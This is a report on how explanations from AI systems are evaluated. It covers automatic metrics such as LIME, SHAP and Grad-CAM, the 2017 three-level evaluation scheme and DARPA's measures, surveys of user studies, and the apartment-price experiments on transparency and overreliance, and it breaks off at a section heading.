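# Evaluating AI explanations: from proxy tasks to human decisions

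## What can be measured when an AI explains itself

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced a particular output. Its methods supplement the output with information such as a list of the factors that counted most, a highlighted patch of an image, or a comparable past case. In medicine, lending and criminal justice, a person often has the final say over an AI system's recommendation, and an explanation is meant to help this person tell good recommendations from bad ones. To test explanations, some researchers score them with a formula, some ask people to predict the system's output or rate the explanation, and some measure whether people make better decisions. Since 2017, many researchers have sorted these tests into three levels, according to whether people take part and how closely their task resembles the real one.

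Most of the experiments involve a predictive model, a program that takes facts about a case, called features, and predicts an outcome that isn't yet known. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes. Some models, such as a short points table, are simple enough to read. Others, such as neural networks, combine features through so many adjustable numbers that nobody can follow the calculation by eye. Explanation methods exist mainly for these models.

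A loan officer at a small bank, for example, must decide whether to lend to an applicant who earns £30,000. The bank's model estimates the risk of default at 40 percent, against an average of 20 percent, and recommends refusal. The officer has the file and may have met the applicant.

### Kinds of explanation

The officer's screen might show a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one way to compute these scores. LIME makes many copies of the case with some features missing, runs each copy through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights of the sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted for the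 prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average prediction and reveals the features one at a time, recording how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order usually matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The shares then add up exactly:

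f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for this case, φ₀ is the average prediction and each φᵢ is one feature's contribution. For the applicant, the sum might be 40 = 20 + 14 (low income) + 9 (existing debts) − 3 (long employment).

The attributions depend on how the method treats correlated features. Suppose a model uses only income, and in the bank's records income and years in the job rise together so exactly that either can be calculated from the other. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, learning the years in the job first moves the expected risk from 20 to 40, which leaves nothing for income. In the opposite order, income gets all 20 points. The average gives each feature 10, although the model never uses the years in the job. A variant that treats the features as independent gives income the full 20. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) catalogues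 such variants for the same attribution problem, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes a simple model for which SHAP gives substantial credit to an irrelevant feature.

When the input is an image, the attribution is shown as a heatmap. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses the last layer of an image network that still retains information about position. That layer contains maps, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. To explain a score for "dog", Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly it raises that score, adds the weighted maps together, and keeps only the positive values. The resulting heatmap coarsely highlights the parts of the image that favoured "dog".

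Other explanations contain no scores. An explanation by example shows the past applicants whom the model treats as most similar, and what became of their loans. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. A rule explanation gives a condition that is enough to fix the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), call such rules anchors. In their example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. If the person has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts that they do not, whatever their other features. An anchor's precision is the share of matching cases that get the same output, and its coverage is how many cases it applies to. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that in all three datasets it examines,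 including one of loans from the Lending Club website, some anchors overlapped but pointed to opposite predictions.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Their explanations are meant for refused applicants, who may want to contest the decision or try again. A loan officer would use the same explanation differently, and it may help one of them a lot and the other very little.

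### Five measurements on one loan

A researcher who wants to know whether the officer's explanation is any good can measure at least five things.

The easiest thing to measure is a property of the explanation itself, which can be computed without involving people. Precision is one such metric. An anchor that lists every fact in the applicant's file has perfect precision because only this applicant meets it, but the officer learns nothing from it about anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues point out this problem, which is why their method searches for the shortest rule that is still precise.

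Automatic metrics can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, examined the pointing game, a score that checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object in the picture. They changed the weights for one corner pixel in a transparent model that recognises handwritten digits. This raised the score of every digit equally, so the model's accuracy stayed at 79.51 percent. The model's explanation was exact before and after the change, because anyone can read the weights, yet its pointing-game score fell from 100 percent to zero. In another of their tests, which blanks out pixels in order of importance and measures how much the model's performance falls, a random ranking of pixels scored better than the explanation method Grad-CAM.

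Another measure is how well the officer can predict the model. In forward simulation, the officer sees a new applicant and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the officer predicts whether a refusal would stand if, for example, the applicant's income rose by £5,000. Suppose the bank replaces the overlong anchor with a short one, "if income is below £35,000, refuse". The officer can now predict the model's output for every applicant below that income, but may well think the rule crude and distrust it.

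Distrust is an opinion, and researchers measure opinions separately, through ratings of trust, satisfaction or felt understanding. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, warns that people can report understanding a model well when they don't. It also separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, because reliance also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence.

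In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model trained on real credit data and found a gap between felt and real understanding. Participants generally read what each explanation displayed correctly, but when asked about something it did not contain, they often made up an answer without noticing. Some wrongly judged how important a feature was from the shape of its what-if curve, which plots the model's score as that feature varies. Access to more explanations did not reliably correct the mistake. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common the error is, but in a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot that explained the limits of the explanation being viewed significantly improved participants' ability to spot unsupported conclusions.

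The fourth measurement is whether the officer approves the applicants who would repay and refuses those who would not, and how long each decision takes. An officer who can perfectly predict what the model will recommend may still not know whether the recommendation is right. A persuasive explanation can lead to worse decisions even as every rating of the explanation goes up.

The last thing to measure is the loan's outcome. In an experiment, researchers use old loans with known outcomes, so they can score each decision immediately. A working bank waits years, and a sound decision can still end in default if the borrower falls ill. Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the bank cannot learn which refusals were mistakes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) includes the same difficulty in a medical example, where a doctor who orders no biopsy never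 finds out whether the patient had the disease.

### Three arms

Suppose researchers choose to measure officers' decisions. They randomly assign the officers to groups, called arms, and give every group the same 100 old applications. The AI is right on 80 of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Who decides | Correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Correct overall (100 cases) |
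|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Officer with AI output | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Officer with AI output and explanation | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The officers who saw only the AI's output gained 11 points over the unaided officers, and so did those who also saw the explanation. The incremental effect of the explanation, meaning the difference between decisions made with output plus explanation and decisions made with the output alone, is therefore zero. A study without the output-only group would still find a gain of 11 points, and its readers might wrongly credit the explanation. That comparison is enough for a bank that must buy the whole package or nothing, but it cannot show whether the explanation is worth building.

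Guo and colleagues define the value of an explanation to human decision-makers against a baseline in which the person has already seen the case and the AI's prediction. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tests whether AI models can stand in for human participants, and recommends ranking explanations against one another and against a control with no explanation. Such a control isolates the effect of the explanation only if the people in it still see the AI's output.

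When researchers include a group that gets the AI's advice without an explanation, they often find that the explanation adds little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses a dataset of expert dermatologists, who did no better with advice and an explanation than with advice alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction (30 percent) were more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read explanations written to persuade, whether strongly or weakly. That analysis was exploratory, but without the prediction-only group, a reader might have credited the neutral explanation for the successes.

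### Where the AI is right and where it is wrong

The table shows that the explanation made the officers follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They followed wrong advice in 12 of 20 cases with the bare output and in 18 with the explanation. Following the AI when it is wrong is called overreliance, and the explanation increased it by half. It also reduced underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, from 12 cases to 6. The two changes cancel out in the total, so reporting only overall accuracy would suggest that the explanation had no effect.

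The cancellation depends on how often the AI errs. The explanation raises the officers' accuracy by 7.5 points where the AI is right (from 68 to 74 of 80) and lowers it by 30 points where the AI is wrong (from 8 to 2 of 20). If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the net effect is 7.5p − 30(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. If officers kept the same habits at a branch where the AI is right only 60 percent of the time, the explanation would lower their accuracy by 7.5 points. Experimenters often choose the mix of right and wrong cases themselves, and a single accuracy figure depends on that choice.

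*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports results separately for correct and incorrect AI predictions. Participants answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing the explanation. When the prediction was correct, their accuracy fell from 64.81 to 62.04 percent. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67 percent both times. The statistical test gave no evidence that the explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. A drawback of asking the same person twice is that people may stick with their earlier answer.

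The bottom row of the table sets a harder standard, complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The assisted officers, at 76, did better than the unaided officers but worse than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern on average across 106 experiments. The combination was 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI, with a small correction for sample size. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference, although pooling such varied experiments is a less sensitive test than including a middle arm within one study.

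Two tasks from a single study in their collection show how the standard can be missed or met. The AI was 73 percent accurate on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, so the AI would have done better unassisted. At identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If law or ethics requires a human decision, the relevant measure is the gain over the unaided person, even when the pair does worse than the AI alone.

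### Faithfulness and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps someone do a particular job. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, complain that researchers often test an explanation's faithfulness and then claim that it is useful.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping anyone make a decision, or help without being faithful. An exact list of 300 feature weights is faithful but too long for a loan officer to use. A SHAP chart that shows years in the job as an influence on a model that reads only income is unfaithful, but it could still improve the decision if it sends the officer back to the file, where a note shows that the applicant's contract ends next month. A compliance officer who relied on the same chart to find out which data the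 model uses would get the wrong answer.

For some jobs, faithfulness is most of what matters. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. A developer needs to see this fault, and an explanation that highlighted religious vocabulary would have hidden it. Chen and colleagues keep faithfulness scores as a first check before an expensive study with people. They would accept a score in place of such a study only after someone has shown, for the specific job, that explanations with higher scores also lead to more success.

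## The 2017 proposals for levels of evaluation

Four years before Chen and colleagues set that condition, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed much the same rule for the whole field. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they sorted evaluations into three levels and asked researchers to find out how results at one level relate to those at another. They first posted the paper in February 2017 as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*. They count a system as interpretable if someone can explain it or present it in terms people understand. The scheme therefore covers both simple models people can read and explanations of models they cannot.

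### "You'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim saw two common ways of supporting a claim that a method was interpretable. Some researchers tried the method in an application, or a simplified version of one, and if it proved useful they concluded that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared that a type of model, such as a linear model with few features or a list of if-then rules, was interpretable, and wrote algorithms to find the best model of that type. Both approaches relied largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

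They thought this intuition had some value, because the methods looked reasonable to human beings, who are the right judges. But intuition doesn't help much with comparisons. One model might use only five features, and another might compare each case with five typical past cases. Both are sparse, but nobody could say which was easier to understand, or whether a doctor and a loan officer would give the same answer.

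They also argue that explanations are necessary when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people care about. Machines sort mail by postal code and help aircraft avoid collisions without giving explanations, because either the errors do little harm or long experience has shown that the system works. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. If a clinical system optimises cholesterol levels without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment, error estimates won't account for the omission. Similarly, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance. In such cases an explanation gives a person the chance to notice what the formal statement omits.

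A formula that scores explanations can have the same gap. If the bank cannot write down everything that fairness requires, it will also struggle to write a formula for how well an explanation exposes unfairness. The bank would have to check whether people catch more unfair decisions when they have the explanation.

### Experiments at each level

| Level | Experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim list | When they consider it appropriate |
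|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the exact task, or a simpler or partial version of it | The researcher has a concrete application in mind |
| Human-grounded | Lay people pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change would alter it | The claim concerns explanations in general, or the intended users are hard to recruit |
| Functionally grounded | Researchers improve the accuracy of a model type that people have already shown they can interpret, or do better on a measure such as sparsity | Experiments with people have already validated the model type or measure, the method is still immature, or experiments on people would be unethical |

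An application-grounded test measures how well a system achieves its purpose. A homework-hint system succeeds if students do better on a later test, and a diagnostic aid succeeds if doctors make better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard good results as strong evidence of success because the experiment tests the objective directly. They also warn that these studies need careful design and a lot of time and effort.

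Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations written by people as an important baseline for such a study. For the loan officer, that would mean comparing the SHAP chart with a note from an experienced colleague. This comparison is demanding, but it does not measure what the explanation adds to the model's output. They do not mention the group that would make this possible, one that sees only the output.

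Human-grounded tests cost less because lay participants are more numerous than doctors and can be paid less. They also give the researcher more control. For example, the researcher can test which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. One of the paper's examples concerns topic models, programs that group words that tend to occur together. The experimenter adds an unrelated word to a group and asks people to find it. If they can, they have understood what the group is about.

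Doshi-Velez and Kim want human-grounded tests to depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the model's prediction is correct. In forward simulation, a participant who correctly predicts that the model will refuse a good borrower therefore gets full marks. This makes sense as a test of understanding, but it cannot detect overreliance because the score doesn't depend on whether the participant would have accepted the refusal.

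Functionally grounded tests need no participants and no approval from an ethics board. The hard part is choosing a formula for the score. Improving the score is then an optimisation problem, which is familiar work in machine learning. Doshi-Velez and Kim list two experiments at this level, and for both they assume that earlier experiments with people have shown that the model type is interpretable or that the measure is appropriate.

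### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the three levels as running from the specific to the general, though it is easy to misread them as a ranking from good to bad. They ask that the evaluation match the claim, as in the rest of machine learning, where a game-playing program should beat a strong human player but a new general-purpose method should do well on many standard benchmarks.

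Under this rule, a paper about an algorithm that finds shorter rule lists without losing accuracy does not need human participants, because it can rely on earlier experiments showing that people find shorter lists easier to use. But it cannot conclude that loan officers will make better decisions with the shorter list. For a claim about a particular application, Doshi-Velez and Kim expect a test in that application or an experiment with people on a closely related task.

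The second option is open to broad interpretation. Predicting a model's recommendation about a loan and deciding whether to grant the loan look closely related, since both use the same file, model and explanation. Several experiments later in this report were designed to test whether they are close enough.

### Three open questions and a matrix

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three open problems, one for each pair of levels. The first is which computed measures suit which real applications. The second is what a simplified task must keep to stand in for the real one. The third is what a computed measure should take into account to reflect how people respond to explanations.

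Their proposed way forward begins with a large matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry is how well the method worked on the task. One entry might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia among US patients under 30. With enough entries filled in, a computer could look for a few hidden factors that explain them. The technique, matrix factorisation, gives each task *i* a short list of numbers *uᵢ* and each method *j* a list *vⱼ*, chosen so that

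M_ij ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ

where M_ij is the entry and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Recommendation systems use the same idea to guess how a viewer would rate a film they haven't seen.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media may have similar needs, since both call for a quick decision about a single case. In an invented example with one hidden factor, a short rule list improves accuracy by 6 points at the bedside and 3 points in moderation, and a display of similar past cases improves it by 2 points at the bedside. If the factor is 2 for the bedside, 1 for moderation, 3 for rule lists and 1 for past cases, multiplying the task's value by the explanation's value reproduces all three results. The same multiplication predicts a gain of 1 point for past cases in moderation before anyone runs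 that study.

Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed at what the hidden factors might be. Tasks might differ in how much time the user has, how expert the user is, whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model, and which part of the problem is incompletely specified. Methods might differ in how many units an explanation contains, what those units are (pixels, say, or recognisable objects), and how they combine. Researchers could test each guess cheaply with lay people on simulated tasks.

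Filling the matrix would be expensive because every entry requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for public collections of test problems, with experts available to work through them. In one problem, a clinician would see facts about the patient that the model lacked. In another, a lawyer would use the system's output to look for discrimination in lending.

Each entry in the matrix may also need more than one number. In the invented loan study, the same explanation had no net effect at one branch and did harm at another where the AI was wrong more often. A usable matrix would need at least separate entries for when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

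### DARPA's five measures

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had published a similar plan six months earlier. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals dated 10 August, described three levels of evaluation. Developers would run automated tests as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month, they would test explanations on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Once a year, in a more intensive evaluation, people would use the systems for more complex tasks. DARPA distinguished the levels by cost and frequency, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim focused more on which conclusions each level can support.

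DARPA also wanted to forecast the results that were expensive to obtain. It planned to fund a team to turn psychological theories of explanation into a computational model that would predict an explanation's effectiveness. The contract schedule called for the team to demonstrate, each year in the programme's second phase, that the model could predict how the developers' explanations performed. This is close to the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for.

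The list of measures appears in the slides that programme manager David Gunning presented the next day. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives five:

- User satisfaction: ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is.
- Mental model, meaning the user's understanding of the system: its individual decisions, its strengths and weaknesses, what it will do next and how to intervene.
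- Task performance: whether the explanation improves the user's decisions, along with "artificial decision tasks" that diagnose understanding.
- Trust: whether the user trusts and uses the system appropriately in future.
- Correctability: whether the user can identify and correct the system's errors. Gunning marked this one "extra credit", and the call for proposals considered it beyond most machine learning of the time.

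The DARPA list separates forward simulation, in which people predict what the system will do, from the quality of decisions. The separation isn't complete, because the list counts artificial tasks that test understanding as task performance. A team could therefore report good task performance without showing that anyone made better decisions.

The call for proposals said that the evaluator would compare the new systems with existing machine-learning techniques behind a basic interface. That comparison changes both the model and the explanation, so a better result could come from either. The plan had improved by 2019, when Gunning and Aha listed four conditions in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*: the system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a conventional system that cannot explain itself. Comparing the first two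 shows the effect of adding explanations. They add that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but that explanations have to be judged by how they help users.

### From a good explanation to a good decision

The psychologists on the programme worked out how to take these measurements. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) start from the hypothesis that a good explanation satisfies the user and improves the user's mental model, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If every step in this chain held, a researcher could measure an early one and infer the last.

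They separate the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness with a checklist and don't need to see the explanation in use. Users rate satisfaction after working with the system. To check the satisfaction scale, the team asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so the check shows at most that people give lower ratings to visibly poor explanations. It did not test whether higher ratings are associated with better decisions.

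Hoffman and colleagues describe about a dozen methods for assessing users' mental models, including asking users to draw a diagram of the system, find mistakes in an explanation, or predict what the AI will do. They like prediction tasks because these are quick, but advise researchers to also collect confidence ratings and ask users to justify their answers. They recommend using more than one method because the results can disagree. In one study they cite, people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even wrongly.

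That second result is a problem for the hypothesis because it shows good performance without a good mental model. Hoffman and colleagues write that the link between the two is "not to be taken for granted" and should be tested. They suggest giving 10 to 12 participants a mental-model task and, if the results correspond to performance, measuring only performance in later studies. Most researchers who use a substitute measure test understanding instead, because it takes fewer resources than testing decisions.

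They are less cautious about adoption, writing that perhaps the most powerful and direct way to evaluate a system with explanations is to see how easily prospective users agree to adopt it. But they also say many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations and choose a system simply because it offers explanations. By their own account, then, adoption can reflect a preference that has little to do with performance, though it still matters to whoever has to sell or introduce the system.

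### Two meanings of "proxy task"

Doshi-Velez and Kim title their section on functionally grounded evaluation "No humans, proxy tasks", where the proxy is a formula that stands in for the quality of an explanation. *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses "proxy tasks" to mean tasks that people do, such as predicting the AI's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim would place these tasks at the human-grounded level.

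Both usages are still current. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) use "proxy tasks" in the 2017 sense. Reading the 2020 title in that sense would wrongly suggest that Buçinca and colleagues tested computed scores. In this report, "proxy task" always means a task with human participants, and computed scores are called automatic metrics.

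### What researchers did afterwards

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major AI and data conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing, while 58 percent reported a quantitative evaluation and 22 percent included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23 percent of the user studies, or about 5 percent of all the papers.

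In the four years after Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper, purely anecdotal evaluation became less common and quantitative evaluation slightly more common, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20 percent. The twelve conferences do not include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the figures describe the people who invent explanation methods better than they describe the field as a whole. They also don't show how many of the expert studies measured decisions rather than opinions.

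Nauta and colleagues also distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation. The quantitative evaluations in 73 of the papers measured only one of these, often coherence, which is agreement with what people already know or believe. The classifier that sorted posts on religion used words such as "Posting", so an explanation that highlighted religious vocabulary would be misleading but still score well on coherence.

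Nauta and colleagues collect several serious arguments for automatic metrics. People tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so user studies can penalise a method that accurately explains a model that works in an unexpected way. Small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, more than any user study could cover. Results from user studies are also hard to replicate or compare. Nauta and colleagues also propose building the metrics into training, so that models learn to produce explanations that score well. This would make Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition more important, because training on an unvalidated metric could produce high-scoring explanations that help nobody.

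*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers far more papers and gives a much lower figure. The team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase suggesting that people took part in the evaluation. The team read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the total, reported testing their method with people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, reports that they had expected 30 to 40 percent.

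The 0.7 percent figure is probably too low. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", one of the most common terms for this kind of work, so it missed abstracts that used only that term. The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test with users may not be relevant. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine tenths of the human evaluations, the share would still be only 7 percent. Nauta and colleagues' 22 percent comes from reading every paper in a narrower and more selective set, and is the better estimate for new methods at leading conferences.

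Of the 237 relevant papers, 109 mentioned something like user feedback or human evaluation up front but did not test the method on people. This finding depends less on the search terms than the others do. Some of these papers argued that their method was explainable by design, and others compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier. Among the 128 papers that did test with people, 13 did not report how many took part, and many recruited students for systems meant for pilots or doctors. Many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. All 128 count towards the 0.7 percent, so the share that measured decisions must be smaller.

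More recent surveys describe a similar imbalance. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* draws on eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and finds practice heavily skewed towards functionally grounded tests. It also cites a survey in which the most common measure was the joint performance of people and AI, so the results depend partly on which papers a survey includes. Mangold and colleagues (2025) review 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* and still consider evaluation in general too technical and not concerned enough with users' needs.

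*Unifying VXAI* (2025) sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and reports that many studies still rely on "You'll know it when you see it". It describes the 2017 scheme as distinguishing human-grounded from functionally grounded methods, and calls human-grounded methods the gold standard. That description puts a student who predicts a model's output in the same category as a doctor who uses the output to make a diagnosis.

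## Apartment prices: predicting the model and using it well

Someone who can predict a model's output may still use that output badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both abilities in the same people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants from Mechanical Turk and registered their hypotheses before each one. The final version appeared in 2021 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

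### One model, shown four ways

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The four groups differed only in whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether participants saw the model's weights (a "clear" model) or only its prediction (a "black box"). The first experiment had about 250 people in each of these groups, and another 252 who had no model.

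The clear two-feature model was a formula that participants could work out on paper:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the two-feature model predicted $1,015,000, which the screen rounded to $1.0 million. The eight-feature model kept the same constant and the same weights for bathrooms and square footage, and added weights for the other six features. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction.

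The black-box groups are the output-only arm, so comparing them with the clear groups shows what people gain from seeing how the model works.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first ten of these apartments had ordinary layouts, and the averages for them were:

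| What participants saw | Error in predicting the model | Distance between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
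| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the two weights reduced people's error in predicting the model's output by more than a third, from $206,000 to $132,000, but did not improve their estimates of the selling price. The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black box with eight features. People who saw the clear model said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, but their estimates strayed as far from those predictions as other people's did from the black box's. Following the clear model more closely would have helped, because its own errors on these ten apartments averaged about $180,000 on rounded prices.

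The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. With 750 new participants, the main results were nearly the same, although the difference in confidence disappeared.

In both experiments, among participants given a model, those with the clear eight-feature model did worst both at predicting its output and at estimating prices. A researcher who had only the simulation scores would therefore have been right to reject that display, but would have wrongly expected the clear two-feature model to beat the black boxes. The differences in price error were also small. In the first experiment, the best and worst groups with a model were only $16,000 apart, roughly 1 percent of the average price. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

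### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The researchers invented the twelfth apartment, which has one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's formula gives a price of $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in the same space, so a careful person should estimate a price well below the model's prediction.

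People who saw how the model worked corrected it less. Their average estimates were $1.48 million with the clear two-feature model and $1.38 million with the clear eight-feature model, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million with the corresponding black boxes. The model also overpriced the eleventh apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a clear model made larger errors about that apartment's selling price than people with a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

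A participant only has to do the arithmetic on the screen to predict the model's price, but has to know that a third bathroom adds little value to a small apartment to correct it. The formula leaves this out, and participants can't see the omission from the weights. They have to look at the apartment, notice the odd layout, and then doubt the price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the weights made this harder. One is information overload. With more numbers on the screen, people may not have noticed the bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model had correctly guessed that it would predict a high price, and may have stayed near that number. People with a black box apparently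 assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and this misunderstanding may have pulled their own estimates in the right direction.

Anchoring would also be a problem for any study that combines the two tasks, since asking people to predict the model could change the decision they make next. The third experiment left out the prediction step, though the researchers did this to save time. Its 999 participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model, a measure known as weight of advice:

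weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 when the model predicts $1.0 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave similar weight to the predictions of the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time people with clear models were no worse at correcting the two unusual prices, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment on their own.

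In a pilot for this experiment, participants first estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. People with the clear two-feature model made first estimates closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had probably learned the model's weights from earlier apartments and begun using them in their own estimates. Understanding the model therefore affected their judgment, which is useful as long as the model is right.

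The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. The researchers left out the prediction step to prevent anchoring, and half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the black box at $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap between the groups was $110,000 without the warning and $50,000 with it, which was no longer statistically significant.

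The clear model did harm here even though nobody had guessed its prediction first, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the harm. The effect of the warning fits the overload account. But the researchers did not track what people looked at, and a warning that identifies the problem would help anyone who had missed it, whether or not overload was the reason.

The finding about mistakes also rests on three apartments, two of them invented, which the model overpriced for the same reason. The participants were lay people paid a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for accuracy. Transparency might help more with a different kind of flaw, or with users who know the market. It did help the researchers, who could immediately tell from the $350,000 weight on bathrooms what sort of apartment the model would misprice. But they were looking for a fault, while the participants were pricing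 one apartment after another.

### What forward simulation does well

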